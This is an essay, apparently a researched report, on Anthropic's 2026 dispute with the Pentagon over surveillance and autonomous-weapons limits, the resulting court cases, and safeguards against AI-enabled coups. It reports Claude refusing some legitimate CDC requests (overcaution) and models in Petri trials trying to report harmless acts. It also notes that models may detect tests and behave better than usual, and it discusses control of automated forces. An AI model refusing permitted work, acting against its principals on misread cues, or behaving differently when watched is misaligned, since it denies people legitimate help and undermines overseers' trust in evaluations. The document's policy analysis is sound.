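American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar ones (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but the terms had always excluded the two disputed uses. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these exclusions did not worry the Pentagon at first, and it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

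In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy location data on many people, but until recently it lacked the staff to go through it all. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. That objection would disappear as the models improved, but better models would also be more useful to a ruler who wanted to do without soldiers. Amodei had written about that danger in his January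 essay, but his emails to the Pentagon were mostly about what Claude could safely do.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The best evidence for this comes from his under secretary Emil Michael. He told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No army wants to need a contractor's permission during a battle. But the limits were only written terms. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, alter the model or switch it off.

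Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, thinks the dispute was needless. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that Anthropic was right about the limits of language models, and that the Pentagon was not planning to put them in autonomous weapons anyway. He also complained that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons". The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about a possible future request and who would decide on it.

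### How the government responded

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The California court pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

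Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order. It gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to stop using Claude, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help them during that time. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

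Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
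| Was Anthropic a security risk? | No, since it could not reach models already in use | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would design Claude to withhold some functions |
| Result | The measures were illegal | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

The appeals court decided two to one. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on military AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not authorise the designation.

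The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in late November the request was still pending. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal, and both disputes were still unresolved at the start of December.

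Both courts and Anthropic accept that the Pentagon may buy its AI from somebody else. Anthropic's lawyer argued that if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). They still dispute whether the government may do more than that, and the answer matters a great deal for whether other suppliers will ever refuse. A company can afford to refuse on principle if it risks only one $200 million contract, but Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

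The same court had declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Courts often defer to the executive in wartime, and a leader who wants to misuse an army at home may well be fighting a war abroad or may start one.

### What did rival companies accept?

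OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected.

The published clauses of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon mostly restate rules that the Pentagon already has to follow. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon's directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The contract also forbids using the models for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". A president who invoked the Insurrection Act could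 claim that permission. The limit on surveillance is firmer. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on 2 March that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy will not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. This is convincing for the rules on testing weapons, since the contract cites the January 2023 directive by date, but the published clause on human control has no date. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the company's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "appears to be misleading at best", though it was written before the terms had stopped changing.

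OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It runs its models and safety software on remote servers, and staff with security clearances can follow how the models are used. It argues that keeping the models off the weapons rules out full autonomy, which would need a model on board. Horowitz broadly agrees, because an autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link. But a model on a remote server could still list protest organisers and plan an attack on them, while a much simpler program on each drone identified their faces.

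These safeguards also give OpenAI more practical power over the Pentagon than Anthropic had. OpenAI can check how the military uses its models and block some requests, whereas Anthropic could only have sued. The Pentagon rejected a supplier that had no technical veto and accepted one that nearly has one. Officials may have cared more about the contract's wording than about the technical safeguards, or they may have trusted OpenAI not to use its power.

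Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the version with this phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI says the phrase comes from an early draft and that the company rejected it. The Pentagon says no current contract contains the phrase.

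There are good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency with good reason to ask about dangerous germs. But a refusal rate counts refusals of both lawful and unlawful orders. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 orders, and five of those 100 are illegal. Training that cut refusals to ten would look successful even if the model now obeyed all five illegal orders.

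Less is known about the other suppliers. Hegseth told the company that many of them had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but as of September 2026 the government had not released the contracts under which Google and xAI work on classified networks.

### Why should a company limit an elected government?

Unlike a president, Amodei was not elected and voters cannot remove him. If companies could decide which wars an army fights, a handful of executives would take over a power that belongs to the public. They might use it for their own profit or politics. A company able to disable an army could also help someone seize the state.

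This objection is strong against a company that controls its product after the sale, but weaker against one that declines to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left the military free to do everything that Anthropic opposed. Such a refusal is more like an engineer's resignation than a general's mutiny. It would come closer to a veto if only one company could make the technology, or if every company that could make it agreed on the same limits.

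Horowitz also objects that a company that doubts whether the Pentagon will obey the law has a reason not to work with it at all, and that this has little to do with autonomous weapons in particular. But the type of product seems to matter, because a leader who misuses a program for ordering spare parts still needs thousands of soldiers, any of whom may refuse, while a leader who misuses an autonomous force may need only a few people. A company can reasonably sell the spare-parts program and still refuse to supply autonomous weapons.

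If no supplier sets limits, only legal limits remain, and the president's lawyers are the first to interpret them. A leader also needs only one compliant supplier. If each of four companies independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing an abusive contract, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 24 per cent.

Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI stepped in within hours, much as another officer took over from Xu Qinxian in 1989. Moving the work took longer, and in mid-September the Pentagon was still preparing to shift the last of its classified work away from Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the delay did not restrain the Pentagon, because it could keep using the models it already had.

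Kruck and Johansen (2025) describe a trade-off between expert competence and state control that helps to explain the Pentagon's choice. A government that wants the best technology has to rely on outside experts, who understand it better than officials do and so gain influence over how it is used. If the government insists on tighter control, it may lose the best experts. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but still excluded it. The Pentagon lost less capability than it might have, because other suppliers were nearly as good. The government also did not give up Anthropic's expertise entirely, since officials continued to discuss how to use the company's Mythos model for cyber defence.

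Rulers have long had to weigh loyalty against ability when choosing generals, and an insecure ruler will often prefer a loyal company to a more capable one. He can also punish refusal more harshly than an American president can, and might imprison the owner of a company that refused. Anthropic was able to publish its objections, sue the government and win in one court, although its petition for a rehearing argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

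Anthropic's refusal at least started a public argument about two uses of AI that the government would otherwise have settled in private. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, as did retired senior officers. Congress could end the argument by writing the limits on these uses into law. The limits would then bind every supplier, and nobody could say that a company executive had imposed them.

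### Three approvers and one appointer

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends safeguards that do not depend on suppliers acting ethically. Several officials would have to approve certain uses of an automated force, and no one person would direct enough of it to carry out a coup. The government would also buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty or flaw in one supplier's systems could not affect the whole force.

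Joint approval could be built into the machines, so that they would not leave their base without three electronic signatures. Unlike a written rule, this would stop a president who was willing to ignore the law, unless he could get engineers to remove the check.

Now suppose the three keys belong to the defence secretary, the attorney general and the general in charge of the force, and the president appointed all of them. If they decided independently and each had a 50 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, all three would approve it one time in eight. If the president chose loyalists who each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, all three would approve it 86 per cent of the time. If the second and third simply copied the first, that would rise to 95 per cent, the same as with a single key.

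The power to dismiss officials matters as much as the power to appoint them. If the president could replace each of the independent officials once, his chance of getting three signatures would rise from 12.5 to 42 per cent, and with unlimited replacements he would almost certainly succeed. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still damaged Nixon badly, because they showed the public that something was wrong. Joint approval can therefore be useful even when it fails to stop an order, provided that people learn who refused.

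The keys would restrain a president much better if he could not choose or remove everyone who held them. One could belong to a judge and another to the opposition's leader in the legislature. These two might hesitate while an enemy attacked, but a government could reduce this problem by requiring the extra signatures only for operations inside the country. The rule should depend on where the machines are, which the machines can check, and not on whether the targets are terrorists or foreign agents, because a leader can call his opponents either. The rule would still apply during a real invasion, but the judge and the opposition leader would then have strong reasons to sign quickly.

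Limiting how much force each person commands would help mainly against generals and contractors, because a president normally commands all the units, however finely the law divides them among generals. The limit would have to be well below half the army, since a small automated force could start a successful coup if enough human commanders followed it. Dividing command between the president and American governors is more meaningful. Governors command their own National Guard most of the time, but a president can take control of the Guard in some circumstances.

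Rulers have often divided command to protect themselves, a practice called counterbalancing. An insecure ruler would gladly split his drones among rival generals so that none could move against him alone, but he would be far less willing to give a judge one of the keys needed to use them. Anyone assessing a system of divided command should therefore check whether command is divided at the top, since the lower levels may be divided only to keep the ruler safe.

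Having several suppliers also makes each company easier to replace, as Anthropic discovered. A government could reduce this problem by putting the same legal limits in every contract, so that changing suppliers would not remove them.

### Machines that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which will break the law if its master tells it to. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies, and want developers to design agents that obey at least the core of constitutional and criminal law.

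O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. Earlier writers thought programmers would have to translate laws into computer code, which is hopeless for a word like "unreasonable". A model could compare an order to fire on a crowd with the constitution, the criminal code and past judgments, even if no programmer had foreseen that situation.

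The proposal depends on the quality of the law. In a country with independent courts, a law-following army would be a serious obstacle to an executive coup. In a dictatorship, the ruler can make his orders legal. A machine that faithfully followed East German law would have shot people at the border. The courts that later convicted border guards for such shootings expected them to do more than follow that law.

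Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a model specification published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

The constitution tells Claude to judge legitimacy by considering how somebody is gaining power, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It adds that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change in ways that encourage them. Helping with the most extreme and flagrant attempts to gain power illegitimately is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument. In less clear cases, Claude has to use judgement.

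The constitution allows Claude to refuse openly but not to lie, sabotage the work or resist being switched off or retrained. This keeps the machine's political role small, but it also means that a usurper who controls the training can remove the refusal. The constitution covers the models that Anthropic offers to the general public, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov, so they might not have refused a president's order to close a legislature.

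By contrast, the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide its development from 2027.

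These rules mainly protect against machines that act on their own. They help much less when a human is the danger, because a coup is a dispute over which human should be in control. If a president and a legislature give opposite orders, a machine cannot put human control first without choosing between them. The rule about failing at a task could still lead to a refusal, but only if the rules in question covered illegal orders and the president could not rewrite them.

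### One disputed order

Suppose an American president is behind in an election while officials are still counting the votes. He orders an automated force to take over a counting centre in a large city, saying that an armed group is about to attack it. On Friday a district court declares the order illegal. That evening an appeals court suspends the ruling by two votes to one. The machines have to obey or refuse that night, but the Supreme Court will not consider the matter until Monday.

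| | The president wants to steal the election | The armed group is real |
|---|---|---|
| The machines obey | He has the ballots before the Supreme Court meets | The count is safe |
| The machines refuse | He has to find people who will do it | The count is in danger unless people guard it |

A machine that followed the latest court decision would obey, because the appeals court has suspended the ruling against the president. One that tried to predict the final judgment might refuse. A machine trained on principles like those in Claude's constitution would probably refuse unless the evidence of an attack was very good, because a candidate was sending troops to seize the ballots in his own election. A machine that put human control first would probably obey if its designers had named the president as the person in control.

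If the machines refuse orders, their designers may have decided an election, and half the country will think that a company stole it. But machines that always obey favour whoever already holds office. The designers cannot avoid giving the machines a political role, but they can reduce it and let elected representatives define it.

The evidence a machine needs before it refuses an order should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If one in 20 such orders comes from a usurper, refusing them all is better only if wrongful obedience does more than 19 times as much harm as wrongful refusal. That is plausible when human soldiers can be sent instead, for example to protect a building. It is much less plausible if the country has no human soldiers left, because refusal would then leave the state defenceless, whoever gave the order.

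The best arrangement for this case is probably a narrow refusal that the legislature has written into law beforehand. The machines would stay in their base, report the order to the courts and the legislature, and do nothing else. This would give them no say over who governs. The president could still send soldiers and police, who would have to decide for themselves whether to obey, as they always have. The arrangement works only as long as the government keeps enough soldiers and police.

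Such a refusal would create new weaknesses. A foreign enemy could forge a court ruling to keep the machines in their base during an attack. A president could also divide the operation into harmless parts, as he could with human technicians, so that no system had any information about the ballots. A machine can refuse an illegal order only if it has enough information to recognise it, so the people who control that information can also control much of what it refuses.

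### Have such refusals been tested?

No model that controlled weapons is known to have received an order like this one in a public test. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, to check whether it is secure and does its job. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. The request for minimal refusal rates suggests that a buyer may count a refusal as a defect.

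Public tests of ordinary models come somewhat closer. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to play the user and test another in invented situations. In a first trial, researchers tested whether 14 leading models would cooperate with harmful requests and whether they would report wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to a familiar kind of story more than to any real harm. A machine with this fault might mistake a lawful emergency for a coup because the president's language resembled that of a fictional villain.

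A better test would use pairs of orders that differed only in whether they were legal, and would count both the illegal orders obeyed and the legal orders refused. To be 95 per cent confident that a system obeys fewer than one illegal order in 1,000, testers would have to give it about 3,000 illegal orders without a failure, and those orders would have to resemble the ones a real usurper would give. Even then, a model might detect the test and behave better than usual, or somebody might retrain it afterwards. The testers would have to examine the version the army uses, and repeat the test whenever anybody changed it.
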